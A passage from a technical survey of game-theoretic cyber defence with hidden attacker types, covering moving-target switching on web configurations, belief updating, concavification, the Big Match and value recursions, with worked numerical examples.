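| Transitions | τ | Probabilities of the next state, which may depend on the type |
| Payoffs | U | The defender's and each type's payoffs in each state |
| Discount factors | γ^D, γ^A | One for each side, assumed equal |

At every stage, the attacker's type is drawn anew from a distribution that depends on the state. The defender can therefore expect, say, more database specialists while it is running MySQL.

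If the defender doesn't know the payoffs and transition probabilities, it can learn a commitment by playing against a simulator. The method is a form of Q-learning, which estimates the long-run value of each action in each state. It starts with uniformly random switching and repeats these steps:

1. In state s, draw an attacker type i from θ_s.
2. Choose an action for each side from the current strategies, or occasionally at random so that the simulation also tries other actions.
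3. Get both payoffs and the next state s′ from the simulator.
4. Move the long-run value of this pair of actions towards the payoff plus γ times the value of s′. Do this once for the defender and once for type i.
5. Treat the long-run values in state s as the payoffs of a one-stage Bayesian Stackelberg game, and solve it for the defender's new odds, every type's response and the new value of the state.

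For example, suppose the defender's estimated long-run value for a pair of actions is −4, the immediate payoff is −4, the next state is worth −3 and γ is 0.8. The target is −4 + 0.8 × (−3) = −6.4, and a learning rate of 0.06 moves the estimate from −4 to −4.144. The last step has to include every attacker type, even though only one acted, because a change in the defender's odds may change how the other types respond.

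The defender values the next state by averaging over a new draw of types, while each attacker assumes that it will be the attacker at every later stage. These assumptions agree only if future stages don't affect what the attacker does now.

### The web-application experiment

Sengupta and Kambhampati tested the algorithm on the four web configurations with three attacker types: a database hacker with 269 attacks, a "script kiddie" (an unskilled attacker who uses ready-made tools) with 34, and a mainstream hacker with 48. The type distribution was the same in every state. The defender's payoff included both losses from attacks and switching costs, so the best possible payoff was 0. The discount factor was 0.8, and the results come from six trials.

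The table compares the new algorithm with uniformly random switching, the best strategy from the earlier one-stage model, and a learner that adjusts its odds based on past rewards but does not model an attacker who adapts.

| State | Uniform switching | Reward-based learner | Best one-stage strategy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | Better | About equal | Never enters this state |
| 1 | Better | About equal | Never enters this state |
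| 2 | Better | Better | Better |
| 3 | Better | Better | Better |

In state 3, the reward-based learner did worse than uniform switching. Whenever it favoured a configuration, the attacker changed its attack and made that configuration a bad choice, so the learner kept moving from one to another. The new algorithm took about 151 seconds per trial, compared with 225 for the reward-based learner. A method that looks for Nash equilibria did not finish within an hour.

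In a second version of the game, switches with high switching costs could fail and leave the system in the same state. The new algorithm again beat uniform switching, and it beat the reward-based learner in three of the four states. A separate experiment on placing intrusion detectors in a cloud network had only one attacker type, so it did not test hidden payoffs. All the attackers were simulated and best-responded to the defender's mixed strategy, and the simulator drew their types from the same distribution given to the algorithm. The experiments therefore show how well the algorithm solves the model, but they don't test what happens when that distribution is wrong.

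### Does the algorithm converge?

Sengupta and Kambhampati's algorithm does not always converge to a strong Stackelberg equilibrium of the game, although they claim it does. The network with two monitored segments and the centipede game are both counterexamples, because a game with one attacker type is a special case.

The proof is meant to show that a small difference between two sets of long-run values always shrinks. It assumes that the attacker responds in the same way under both sets, but the attacker's response depends on those values. Suppose the defender has only one option, the attacker is indifferent between two targets, and the defender loses 10 more if the first is attacked than if the second is. Raising the attacker's value for the first target by 0.001 changes the defender's loss by 10. The proof also calculates the attacker's value as if the defender chose its probabilities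 to benefit the attacker.

Kudo and Akimoto worked out that when the recursion converges, it gives the leader's best policy against an imaginary follower who keeps its old estimates of future payoffs when the leader changes its plans. The leader's promises about the future therefore have no effect on this follower.

The estimates do no harm if the follower's current choice never depends on them. Bucarey and colleagues showed in *Stationary Strong Stackelberg Equilibrium in Discounted Stochastic Games* that this is guaranteed only if the follower is myopic or the leader alone controls the next state, and that the recursion converges to the true equilibrium in either case.

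The web application falls into the second group, because the defender alone chooses the next configuration. Their theorem covers one type, but the argument also works for several types. No type can affect the next state, so each maximises its current payoff, and the defender faces an ordinary planning problem. The convergence claim is therefore sound for the main experiment. The argument doesn't apply to the cloud network, where a successful attack changes the state, or to the two-server game, where expulsion depends on both sides' choices.

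### Choosing when to switch

Li, Shen and Zheng let the defender choose how long to stay in each configuration and where to go next. Each attack takes a random time to succeed, and the attacker then earns a payoff per unit of time until the defender moves again. Stages have different lengths, so this is a semi-Markov model. The defender minimises its long-run cost per unit of time, counting attack losses and migration costs.

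Suppose an attack always takes half a unit of time and then costs the defender 4 per unit, and each migration costs m. A defender who stays for time τ, where τ is at least 0.5, pays

(4(τ − 0.5) + m)/τ = 4 + (m − 2)/τ

per unit of time. If m is less than 2, it should move every half unit, just before the attack succeeds. If m is more than 2, it should move as rarely as possible.

The attacker knows the defender's policy and the previous configuration, and attacks cannot affect which configuration comes next. The attacker therefore loses nothing by maximising its payoff for the current period, so the defender can plan state by state. Li, Shen and Zheng rescale the costs and transition probabilities to make the stages equally long, then use value iteration, solving a mixed-integer program for each configuration and each candidate length of stay. They prove that this method gets as close as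 desired to the best policy, apart from the error caused by the spacing of the candidate lengths.

They used the same four configurations and three attacker types as the web-application game, with priors of 15% for the script kiddie, 35% for the database hacker and 50% for the mainstream hacker. Unlike Sengupta and Kambhampati, they assumed the defender knew all the payoffs. Their policy cost less than the one-stage strategy and uniform switching, mainly because it could avoid high-cost moves from particular configurations. The advantage was smaller when staying put cost nearly as much as moving.

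With fixed periods and moderate migration costs, the best policy was to settle on PHP with PostgreSQL permanently. Once migration costs were more than 0.3 times their default level, all three methods produced policies with the longest stay allowed. How far these results apply to a real system depends on how its migration costs compare with its losses from attacks. The vulnerability scores don't determine the relative size of the two, so Li, Shen and Zheng tried a range of values.

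### A good policy on average

These models assume that types are drawn afresh or, in Li, Shen and Zheng, that the defender never updates its prior. The defender gets a policy that is good on average but learns nothing about the intruder it faces.

Suppose the prior chance of a thief is 10%, so the defender guards A 25% of the time, and ignore expulsion. A thief who stays hits A at every stage, and the defender loses 3 per stage on average, or 30 over ten stages. A saboteur would have hit B, so the first hit on A reveals that the intruder is a thief, but the defender still guards A only 25% of the time. Guarding A 75% of the time after that first hit would cut the average loss to 0.75 per stage, at least against a thief who did not anticipate the change.

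Sengupta and Kambhampati say in a footnote that a defender who can interact with a real attacker should update the type probabilities after each action. They simulated attackers because reinforcement learning needs far more interaction than real intruders provide. The solution concept also hinders updating. *A First Order Meta Stackelberg Method for Robust Federated Learning* (2023) points out that a Bayesian Stackelberg equilibrium, unlike a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, fixes the defender's strategy before the game starts.

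*Meta Stackelberg Game* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) lets the defender adapt after simulated training. Its setting is federated learning, in which many devices train a shared AI model without pooling their data, and some send in harmful updates. The attack type, which includes the attackers' aim and method, does not change during training. The defender first trains in simulation against many types, looking for a policy that is easy to adjust. Then, during the first 50 or 100 rounds of real training, it adjusts the policy using the updates it receives. Neither simulated training alone nor adaptation from a random starting policy was enough to stop the attacks.

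If types are drawn afresh each round, studying one attacker is pointless, but the defender may still be able to learn about the population. *Learning in Bayesian Stackelberg Games With Unknown Follower's Types* (Bollini, Bacchiocchi and colleagues, 2026) analyses a leader who knows neither the types' payoffs nor their frequencies. If the leader sees only the followers' actions, it cannot guarantee that its average shortfall from the best commitment will shrink to zero. The leader can guarantee this if it also learns each follower's type after each round.

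### Keeping the type fixed

Albert and colleagues studied a leader who faces the same follower, with the same hidden type, in every round. The follower is fully strategic and cares about the future as much as the leader does, so it may act against its immediate interest to mislead the leader. A well-known pricing result suggests that the leader then gains nothing from learning. A buyer who expects a purchase to raise the price will hold back, and a seller facing one buyer with a fixed valuation can do no better than offer the same price every time.

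The pricing result does not hold in the two-server game. Suppose there are two stages, no expulsion and no discounting, and the attacker has a 25% chance of being a thief. The best fixed commitment is to guard A 75% of the time, which gives a total loss of 1.5. Both types then attack B, so the defender learns nothing about the attacker's type.

Now suppose the defender guards A half the time at stage 1. It commits to guarding A at stage 2 with probability 3/4 if the first hit was on A and 5/12 if it was on B. The thief then earns 2.25 in total and the saboteur 2.75, whichever server they hit first. With ties broken in the defender's favour, the thief hits A first and the saboteur hits B. Slightly different probabilities would make each type strictly prefer its choice. The defender loses 2.75 to a thief and about 0.92 to a saboteur, or 1.375 on average. It accepts a larger loss to thieves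 in order to lose less to saboteurs, who are more common.

The plan depends on the defender keeping its promise. After a hit on B, the defender knows it faces a saboteur and would rather guard A only 25% of the time. A thief who expected the defender to do this would hit B first and earn 2.75. Economists call this the ratchet effect, in which people hide what they know if they expect others to use it against them.

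Albert and colleagues proved that when payoffs in games of this kind are random, the probability that the leader gains from learning approaches 1 as the number of types grows. They also proved that the best learning policy is at least as good for the leader as a fixed policy in which the follower can report its type directly. Finding the best policy is NP-hard, so they developed a mixed-integer program and some faster approximations. The most successful approximation learns during the first few rounds and then stops adapting.

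Their game has no changing state, so an attacker cannot gain a foothold or be thrown out. The credible sets of Dibangoye and colleagues handle a changing state, but only for one follower whose payoffs the leader knows. It should be possible to combine the two approaches. The defender would keep a separate credible set for each type, find each type's best response once the policy was complete, and average the results, weighted by the prior. The number of records already grows quickly with one type, and each further type would add another set.

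## What repeated actions reveal about hidden payoffs

A defender who does not commit to a strategy can still learn the attacker's type, because an attacker who acts on its aims reveals something about them. From here on, we assume that neither side commits to a strategy, that both see every attack and defence, and that the attacker's type stays the same throughout the game.

### How beliefs move

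Suppose a thief hits server A with probability 3/4, a saboteur hits it with probability 1/4, and the defender starts out thinking the two equally likely. After one hit on A, Bayes' rule puts the probability of a thief at

(1/2 × 3/4) / (1/2 × 3/4 + 1/2 × 1/4) = 3/4.

A second hit on A raises the defender's probability that the attacker is a thief to 9/10. The calculation is easier in odds, because each hit on A multiplies the odds of a thief by 3 and each hit on B divides them by 3. A hit on A followed by a hit on B therefore brings the probability back to 50%. The defender's choices do not enter the formula, although they affect which strategy the attacker wants to use.

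Before the first hit, the defender knows that its belief is about to move to 3/4 or to 1/4, with equal probability, so the average of its possible new beliefs is 1/2. At a belief of 3/4, it expects a hit on A with probability 5/8, which would raise the belief to 9/10, and a hit on B with probability 3/8, which would lower it to 1/2. The average is 3/4. A process whose expected next value always equals its current value is a martingale. Beliefs must behave this way, because a defender who expected its belief to rise should already have raised it. (The average is taken from the defender's point of view. If the attacker really is a thief, the first hit moves the belief from 1/2 to 5/8 on average.)

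Because the defender's belief is a martingale, there is a limit to how much the defender can learn in total. Its changes at different stages are uncorrelated, so their expected squares add up to the expected square of the overall change. If the prior probability of a thief is p, that sum is at most p(1 − p), which it reaches only if the defender ends up certain. From an even prior, the limit is 1/4, and the first hit in the example accounts for 1/16, a quarter of it. Over N stages, the belief therefore moves by at most √(p(1 − p)/N) per stage on average, which is 0.05 for an even prior and 100 stages. So at most stages of a long contest, either the defender is already nearly certain of the type or the two types behave almost identically.

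If every type of attacker plays the same strategy, the defender's odds on which type it faces never change, however long it watches. Such a strategy is called non-revealing.

### Hiding the type or using it

The simplest zero-sum version of the two-server game shows what the attacker gains and loses by hiding which server it values. A thief earns 1 from a successful hit on A and nothing from B, and a saboteur's payoffs are the reverse. The prior gives the two types equal probability, there is no expulsion (c = 0), and the defender does not observe its losses during play.

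In a one-stage game, each type hits the server it values. The defender picks the right server half the time, so the attacker earns 1/2 on average. In a repeated game, though, that hit reveals the attacker's type, and a defender who knows it faces a thief can guard A forever and lose nothing.

An attacker of either type can hide which server it values by tossing a coin to choose its target. Half of its attacks then go to the server it doesn't value, and half of the rest fail, so it earns 1/4 per stage on average. The table compares four plans for two stages, assuming that the defender knows the plan and responds as well as it can.

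| Attacker's plan | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hit the valued server at both stages | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Hit the valued server with probability 3/4, then always | 0.375 | 0.25 | 0.625 |
| Toss a coin, then hit the valued server | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Toss a coin at both stages | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

The defender can hold the attacker to a total of 3/4 by tossing a coin to choose which server to guard at stage 1 and then, with probability 3/4, guarding the server that was just hit. An attacker who hits A first then earns at most 1/2 + 1/4, and one who hits B first earns at most 0 + 3/4. The value per stage is therefore 3/8.

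An attacker who hides its type until the last of N stages earns an average of 1/4 + 1/(4N) per stage, which is 1/3 for three stages and 0.2525 for a hundred. In the long run, no strategy averages more than 1/4, the expected payoff of an attacker who does not know its own type. Knowing its type doubles the attacker's payoff in a single stage but adds almost nothing to its average over a long contest.

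The risk of expulsion makes hiding less attractive. Suppose c = 1/2. An attacker who tosses a coin at stage 1 still earns 1/4 there, but the defender guesses right half the time and expels the attacker in half of those cases, so the attacker reaches stage 2 with probability 3/4. Its total is 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.625, compared with 0.75 without expulsion. For any c, the two-stage total is 3/4 − c/4. If every failed hit leads to expulsion (c = 1), the total is 1/2, and hiding earns the attacker no more than using its type at once.

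If there is any chance of expulsion (c > 0), a defender who keeps choosing by coin toss eventually expels every attacker. The long-run average payoff is then zero for both types, so plans should be compared by their total payoffs. Long-run averages are useful for contests in which the attacker can stay indefinitely, so we keep c = 0 for now.

### The concavification theorem

Aumann and Maschler found the long-run value of every zero-sum game in which the players repeat a fixed matrix game that only one of them knows. Let u(p) be the value of a single stage when the attacker ignores its type and the defender believes with probability p that the attacker is a thief. This is the value of the average of the two payoff matrices. In the two-server game, the average payoff is p for an unguarded hit on A and 1 − p for an unguarded hit on B, so u(p) = p(1 − p).

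By the theorem, the long-run value is cav u, the smallest concave function that is nowhere below u. Its graph has the shape of a string stretched tightly over the graph of u. If u is already concave, the string follows the graph everywhere. Otherwise, it runs straight across each gap where the graph sags.

The function u(p) = p(1 − p) is concave, so the attacker does best by never letting its type affect its actions, and the long-run value from an even prior is u(1/2) = 1/4. The value is zero if the defender starts out certain of the attacker's type.

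With other payoffs, the attacker does best by fully revealing its type. Suppose hits never earn the attacker anything but can expose it. A thief's tools leave traces on server B, a saboteur's leave traces on server A, and an attacker loses 1 if it hits the server where it leaves traces while the defender is guarding it. A thief can hit A at every stage and a saboteur can hit B, so neither ever loses anything. The defender learns the type from the first hit but cannot use it to make the attacker lose. An attacker that hid its type would lose 1/4 per stage from an even prior. Here u(p) = −p(1 − p), which is zero at p = 0 and p = 1 and negative in between, so its concave envelope is zero everywhere.

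The attacker can also do best by disclosing only part of its secret. *Zero-sum Stochastic Games* (Renault, 2015) gives an example, which we can read as a game where the defender can prepare for sabotage, prepare for theft, or set a trap that works only if the attacker hits the server its type does not favour. The table shows what the attacker gains.

| | Defender prepares for sabotage | Defender prepares for theft | Defender sets the trap |
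| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Thief hits A | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Thief hits B | 4 | 0 | −2 |
| Saboteur hits A | 0 | 4 | −2 |
| Saboteur hits B | 0 | 4 | 2 |

With an even prior, an attacker who hides its type earns nothing, because it loses as much to the trap as it gains. An attacker who reveals its type also earns nothing, because the defender prepares for that type. But suppose the thief hits A at the first stage with probability 3/4, the saboteur does so with probability 1/4, and each then hits the same server forever. After a first hit on A, the defender believes with probability 3/4 that it faces a thief. It loses 3 per stage if it prepares for sabotage and 1 per stage with either of its other two options. After a first hit on B, the roles of thief and saboteur are reversed. The attacker therefore earns 1 per stage, which is the height of the string at p = 1/2.

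### Why the theorem holds

The attacker's half of the proof generalises this example. By ignoring its type, the attacker can earn at least u(p) per stage at any belief p. It can also first move the defender to one of several beliefs p₁, p₂, …, with any probabilities λ₁, λ₂, … for which these beliefs average to the prior. To do this, type k sends signal s with probability λ_s p_s(k)/p(k), where p_s(k) is the probability of type k under belief p_s. In the trap game, this formula gives the 3/4 and 1/4. The attacker then ignores its type from then on and earns the average of u over the new beliefs. The best such average is cav u(p). The signals are ordinary actions in the first few stages, so their effect on the long-run average payoff vanishes.

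This step is called splitting, and with two types the attacker never needs to split a belief into more than two. Methods for solving continuous-time games rely on a similar fact. According to *Fast Strategy Solving for the Informed Player* (2026), the informed side never needs to randomise over more actions at any point than there are types, and the uninformed side needs at most one more than the number of types.

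The defender's half of the proof must show that the attacker can't do better than cav u. Suppose the number of stages, N, is known, and the defender knows the attacker's strategy, updates its belief accordingly, and at each stage plays its best strategy for the average game at that belief. If the attacker's types behaved identically, the defender would lose at most u at its current belief. Because the types may behave differently, it can lose more, but the excess is at most proportional to the expected change in its belief. By the martingale bound, those changes average at most √(p(1 − p)/N) per stage. The beliefs average to the prior, p, so the average of u over them cannot exceed cav u(p). The attacker's average payoff is therefore at most cav u(p) plus an error of order 1/√N.

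The weakness of this argument is that a real defender cannot compute its belief, because it does not know the attacker's strategy. In 1975, Elon Kohlberg constructed a defender strategy that does not use beliefs. He used David Blackwell's theory of approachability, which concerns players who want to keep several running averages within limits at the same time.

In the two-server game, the defender keeps two scores. One is what it would have lost so far if the attacker were a thief, which goes up by 1 with every unguarded hit on A. The other is what it would have lost to a saboteur, which goes up by 1 with every unguarded hit on B. From an even prior, the aim is to keep both averages at or below 1/4. (In general, the limits come from a straight line that touches cav u at the prior and is nowhere below it. The heights of the line at its two ends are the limits for the two types.)

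Blackwell's strategy looks at how far each average is above its limit and guards accordingly. In this game, the defender guards A with a probability equal to the thief's share of the total excess. If the averages after 100 stages are 0.35 for a thief and 0.30 for a saboteur, the excesses are 0.10 and 0.05, and the defender guards A with probability 2/3. If only one average is too high, it guards that server for certain. If neither is, it may do as it likes. As Mannor, Perchet and Stoltz (2018), in *A Primal Condition for Approachability with Partial Monitoring*, state the result, the distance between the running averages and the target shrinks at least as fast as 2M/√n, where n is the number of stages and M is the largest possible length of a stage's loss vector. Here M is 1, so after 400 stages the averages are within 0.1 of the target. (To be exact, their bound averages over the defender's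 own randomising at each stage.)

This strategy works whatever the attacker does. The defender needs no model of how thieves behave, no belief about which type it faces, and no knowledge of how long the contest will last. The prior matters only for setting the two limits.

The defender does need to see the hits. *Approachability of Convex Sets in Games with Partial Monitoring* (Perchet, 2018) extends the argument to defenders who see only signals. A strategy is then non-revealing if every type produces the same distribution of signals, even if the types act differently. Suppose the two-server defender sees no hits. A thief can then hit A at every stage and a saboteur can hit B without revealing their types, so both can use their knowledge forever and earn 1/2 per stage instead of 1/4. A log of past hits therefore halves the defender's long-run loss, even though an attacker who knows about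 the log acts so that it reveals nothing about the attacker's type.

### How fast the advantage wears off

*On Repeated Zero-Sum Games with Incomplete Information and Asymptotically Bounded Values* (Sandomirskiy, 2015) studies the error term in games where u is zero at every belief, so everything the attacker earns comes from its secret. The error bound allows the attacker's total earnings over N stages to grow as fast as √N, and in 1971 Shmuel Zamir found a game in which they do. In other games of this class, the total never exceeds a fixed limit.

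Whether the attacker's total gain keeps growing depends on how the defender's best strategy responds to its belief about the attacker's type. In Zamir's game, the best probability for the defender's first action falls gradually from 1/2 to 1/4 as its belief moves from one type to the other. Each small release of information changes the defender's behaviour slightly, and the attacker can profit from many such releases. If the defender's best strategy instead stays constant over whole ranges of beliefs and jumps between them, the attacker gains nothing from small releases, and Sandomirskiy proves that its total gain is bounded. In one example, the defender switches from one action to the other when it considers both types equally likely. The attacker does best by revealing its type at the first stage. If both types are equally likely at the start, it earns 1/2 in total, however long the game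 lasts.

The same contrast appears in a model where an insider trades with someone who does not know what an asset is worth. The insider's total profit grows like √N if prices can take any value, but stays bounded if prices move in fixed steps, because even the smallest price change then reveals a lot about the asset's worth.

### Other ways to judge a long contest

Players might care about more than a long-run average. An operator may need successful hits to stay below 1% of stages, or may care about how much its losses fluctuate. Castellon Koltun, Lehrer and Solan (2025), in *The Maxmin Value of Repeated Games with Incomplete Information on One Side*, allow any payoff that stays the same when play changes in only finitely many stages. They prove that the most the informed player can guarantee is still the concavification of u, where u is now the value of the whole contest when neither player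 knows the type.

The informed player therefore needs to release information only once, at the start. If it released some later, the opponent could wait until then, play well afterwards, and lose nothing by waiting. This reasoning fails for discounted payoffs and for contests with few stages, because early stages count in both. The timing of disclosure then matters a great deal, as it did in the two-stage game.

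In their proof, the uninformed player plays well for its current belief and revises its strategy only when that belief has changed appreciably. It can do this only if it knows the informed player's strategy. The proof therefore shows that the informed player can get no more, but unlike Kohlberg's strategy, it doesn't give the defender a guarantee against an unknown attacker. For some of these payoffs no such guarantee exists, and the most the informed player can secure is strictly less than the lowest payoff to which the uninformed player can be sure of holding it.

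An attacker gains more from private knowledge of its type when that type can change. Suppose the type in the two-server game stays the same from one stage to the next with probability α, and only the attacker sees it change. Renault reports that the long-run value is α/(4α − 1) when α is between 1/2 and 2/3. At α = 1/2, the defender can learn nothing about the current type from the past, and the attacker earns 1/2 per stage. The attacker earns 0.4 at α = 2/3 and 1/4 when the type never changes. In 2015, Renault listed the value for α = 0.9 as an open problem.

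Shaiderman (2025) shows in *On the Monotonicity and Rate of Convergence of the Markovian Persuasion Value* that the informed player's average value in such games never rises as the discount factor δ increases, if the prior equals the long-run distribution of types. The proof uses an adversary who can erase the uninformed player's memory. After an erasure, that player's belief returns to the prior and the game restarts, so the informed player can use its information as if the future did not matter. Shaiderman also proves that if the chain of types mixes well, the value approaches its long-run limit faster than the bound of order √(1 − δ) known for fixed types.

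### The Big Match

So far the attacker's actions have changed the defender's beliefs but not the shared state. The theory becomes much harder when they change both. The standard test case is the Big Match, which Dean Gillette introduced in 1957 with payoffs that both sides know.

To illustrate the game, suppose that at each stage a defender keeps an archive online or takes it offline, and an attacker strikes or waits. A strike ends the contest, and the attacker then earns 1 at every stage from then on if the archive was online, or nothing if it was offline. While the attacker waits, it earns 1 for each stage the archive is offline, because the business cannot work, and nothing for each stage it is online.

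The value is 1/2 per stage for every length of contest, and the defender can guarantee this by tossing a coin at each stage. The attacker's problem is harder if it doesn't know how long the contest will last. If it strikes with the same probability at every stage, the defender can keep the archive offline until the strike comes, and the attacker earns nothing from then on. If it never strikes, the defender leaves the archive online. *A tutorial on Zero-sum Stochastic Games* (2019) points out that letting the probability depend on the stage number doesn't help either, because the defender can keep the archive offline until hardly any chance of a strike remains and then leave it online for good.

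In 1968 David Blackwell and Tom Ferguson found a strategy for the attacker based on the defender's past actions. Let m be the number of offline stages so far minus the number of online stages. The attacker strikes with probability 1/(m + M + 1)², where M is a whole number chosen beforehand. If the defender has mostly been offline, the attacker has been earning well and rarely strikes. If the defender has mostly been online, a strike becomes likely. Renault's notes prove that over T stages the attacker earns at least M/(2(M + 1)) − M/(2T) on average. With M = 9 and T = 1,000, that is about 0.446.

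History-dependent play also protects against smaller uncertainties. *Robust Optimization in Stochastic Games* (Neyman, July 2026) proves that in every zero-sum stochastic game with finitely many states and actions, a player can use one nearly optimal strategy for all sufficiently similar ways of weighting the future. A player who is slightly wrong about its own patience, or the opponent's, therefore loses little. The result applies to games with known payoffs. The Big Match again shows why such a strategy may need memory.

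### The Big Match with a hidden type

Two types of attacker now split the archive payoffs. The thief earns only by striking while the archive is online, and the saboteur earns only in stages when it waits while the archive is offline. Both types can strike, but a strike earns the saboteur nothing. The defender sees everything except the attacker's type and initially considers the two types equally likely.

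If the two types behave identically, the defender faces an ordinary Big Match with all the payoffs halved, which has value 1/4. The concavification is also 1/4, but the attacker can get 0.316, which is more than the theorem would allow if it still applied.

Suppose both sides know how many stages there will be, and measure time as a fraction of the contest. The saboteur never strikes. The thief picks a random time to strike, with probability density equal to one divided by the time remaining, so it has certainly struck by the time 63% of the contest has passed. As stages pass without a strike, the defender becomes surer that it faces a saboteur. Until the 63% point, the defender's expected loss from theft if the archive is online equals its expected loss from sabotage if the archive is offline. The attacker earns (1 − 1/e)/2, or about 0.316, per stage. The defender can hold it to this by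 putting the archive online with probability 0.37 divided by the fraction of the contest remaining, until that probability reaches 1. The defender can keep the archive online more often as the end approaches because a late strike does less harm.

A defender who does not know the length of the game can't do this. Let s be the highest probability, across all stages, that its strategy has the archive online if no strike has come yet. A thief can strike at a stage where this probability is close to s, and a saboteur who waits forever earns at least 1 − s per stage in the long run. With an even prior over the two types, the attacker's average is therefore at least 1/2, whatever s is.

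| Archive game, even prior | Attacker's average per stage |
| --- | --- |
| Both types behave identically | 0.25 |
| Long contest of known length | 0.316 |
| Attacker's guarantee if nobody knows the length | 0.316 |
| Defender's guarantee if nobody knows the length | 0.50 |

The attacker loses nothing by not knowing the game's length, as Ziliotto's theorem on absorbing games implies, but the defender loses a lot. There is no single number that both sides can guarantee, so the game has no uniform value.

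Sorin's *"Big Match" with lack of information on one side* (1984) was the first study of stochastic games with incomplete information. It proved that, for a class of games like this one, both guarantees and the limit of the values for known lengths exist, but the guarantees need not agree. The paper also found that these games lack some algebraic properties of ordinary stochastic games. For example, the limit values of an ordinary stochastic game with whole-number payoffs and fractional transition probabilities solve polynomial equations with whole-number coefficients, but the archive game's (1 − 1/e)/2 does not.

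### Which side moves the state

In *Stochastic Games with a Single Controller and Incomplete Information*, Vieille, Solan and Rosenberg proved that if only the informed player's actions affect the next state, the game has a long-run value that both sides can guarantee without knowing how long the game will last. If only the uninformed player's actions affect the next state, each side still has a best guarantee, but the two guarantees may differ.

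The game is simpler with an informed controller, because the attacker then decides both how the state moves and how much its actions reveal. The defender's choice affects only the current payoff, so it can do no better than respond well at each stage to the current state and its belief about the attacker's payoffs. Renault's *The value of Repeated Games with an informed controller* uses this to reduce the game to a planning problem for the attacker alone. It also covers types that change over time and defenders who see only signals, as long as the attacker can always work out what the defender has seen. *Existence of the uniform value in repeated games* (Gensbittel, Oliu-Barton and Venel, 2013) extends the result to a controller who knows more than the opponent but not everything. These models would fit an intruder who spreads through a network while the defender can only choose which machines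 to watch.

A defender who controls the state can be in the less comfortable position. Suppose an intruder, either a saboteur or a thief, has reached the control system of a factory. While the factory runs, the intruder can interfere with it or lie low. Interfering gives a saboteur 1 per stage and a thief −2, because it wastes access that the thief wants for other purposes. Lying low gives either type 0. At any stage the defender can close the factory for good, after which a saboteur gets 2 per stage and a thief gets −1. As before, the defender loses whatever the intruder gains and initially considers the two types equally likely.

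The intruder can guarantee an average payoff of 1/4. A thief never interferes. A saboteur interferes from the start with probability 1/2 and otherwise never does. If the defender sees interference, it knows that it faces a saboteur and keeps the factory running, because that loses 1 and closing loses 2. If it sees none, it believes with probability 2/3 that it faces a thief, and closing the factory and leaving it open are both worth zero. The intruder interferes with probability 1/4, so the average payoff is 1/4.

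If the defender doesn't know the game's length, the lowest average loss it can guarantee is 1/2. Under any plan, both types can avoid interfering until the chance that the defender will still close the factory is negligible. If it has closed the factory by then, it loses 2 to a saboteur and gains 1 from a thief, an average loss of 1/2. If it hasn't, the saboteur starts to interfere and earns 1 while the thief earns nothing, so the defender again loses 1/2 on average. If the defender knows the length, it can hold its average loss to 1/4. After each stage without interference, it closes the factory with a probability of one divided by the number of stages left. After a stage with interference, it lets the factory run for another stage. A saboteur then averages at most 1, whether or not it interferes. A thief averages at most −1/2, because it loses more by interfering than it saves by delaying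 the closure.

These payoffs come from an example by Castellon Koltun and colleagues. In their game the state never changes, and the uninformed player chooses a certain action infinitely often, which takes the place of closing a factory. The researchers also observe that any game whose state changes without chance can be rewritten as one with a fixed state and a more complicated payoff, which explains why the same gap appears in both games.

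In the web application with four configurations, the defender alone chooses the next state. If the attacker's type were fixed rather than redrawn at each stage, the defender would be an uninformed controller, and it could guarantee itself less in the long run than it could achieve if it knew how many stages the game would last.

In the archive game, neither side is the sole controller, because the attacker decides when the contest ends and the defender's choice determines how it ends. The same is true of expulsion in the two-server game. Ziliotto conjectured that a broad class of such games behaves like absorbing games. The class includes every game in which both players observe one part of the state perfectly and the hidden part never returns to a value it has left. A type that never changes meets this condition, so the conjecture covers any finite zero-sum contest with a shared observed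 state and a fixed private type. Under the conjecture, the values for known lengths converge, and a better-informed attacker can guarantee the limit without knowing the length. The conjecture does not include a similar guarantee for the defender.

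## Computing play when one side's payoffs are hidden

If both sides know the discount factor, a finite zero-sum game in which only the attacker has private payoffs has a value, so there is no gap between what each side can guarantee. Both sides also have optimal strategies. Finding them takes two recursions, because the defender cannot use the one that gives the attacker its strategy.

### The recursion on state and belief

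Shapley's recursion works backwards with one value for each state. When the attacker's payoffs are hidden, the value also depends on the defender's belief μ about the attacker's type. Let V(z, μ) be the value of playing on from state z with belief μ. It satisfies

When only the maximizing player knows the payoff type k, the value of the game at observed state z and belief μ satisfies V(z, μ) = max over σ, min over τ of Σ μ(k) σ_k(a) τ(b) [ r(z, a, b; k) + δ Σ p(z′ | z, a, b) V(z′, μ_a) ], where σ_k is the informed player's mixed action when the type is k, τ is the opponent's mixed action, r is the stage payoff, δ is the discount factor, p gives the state transition probabilities, and μ_a is the opponent's belief about k, updated by Bayes' rule after seeing action a.

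The outer sum runs over types k and both sides' actions, and the inner sum over next states z′. The attacker's strategy σ has a separate set of probabilities for each type, while the defender has only one set, τ, because it does not know the type. The payoff r is the attacker's gain. Bayes' rule gives the belief μ_a after action a, so the last term includes the attacker's future loss from whatever the action reveals. Repeating the calculation from any starting guess converges to V, for the same reason as in Shapley's game.

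Take the version of the two-server game in which a thief earns 1 from A and nothing from B, and a saboteur the reverse. Let δ = 0.9 and c = 1/2, with two stages left. At the last stage each type hits the server it values and the defender guards the likelier target, so V is the smaller of the two types' probabilities. One stage earlier, with an even belief, suppose each type hits its own server with probability q, where q is at least 1/2. The attacker earns q/2 now and survives with probability 3/4. Whichever server it hits, the defender's belief in the type that values that server becomes q. The other type then has probability 1 − q, which is the value of the last stage. The attacker's total is

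q/2 + 0.9 × 0.75 × (1 − q) = 0.675 − 0.175q.

The best choice is q = 1/2, a coin toss, which gives a value of 0.5875. In general, the attacker gains by hiding its knowledge as long as δ(1 − c/2) is more than 1/2. If every failed hit led to expulsion, δ(1 − c/2) would be 0.45, and the attacker should use its knowledge at once.

### Why the defender cannot use it

The recursion also produces a minimising τ, but the defender cannot play it without knowing σ, because it needs σ to update its belief, as with the long-run theorem.

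The defender could assume that the attacker plays the equilibrium σ. In the example, that attacker tosses a coin at the first stage, so the defender's belief stays at 50%. The defender then expects to lose 1/2 at the last stage whichever server it guards, so it may as well toss a coin again. A thief who ignores the equilibrium and hits A twice then earns 0.5 + 0.675 × 0.5, or about 0.84, instead of 0.59.

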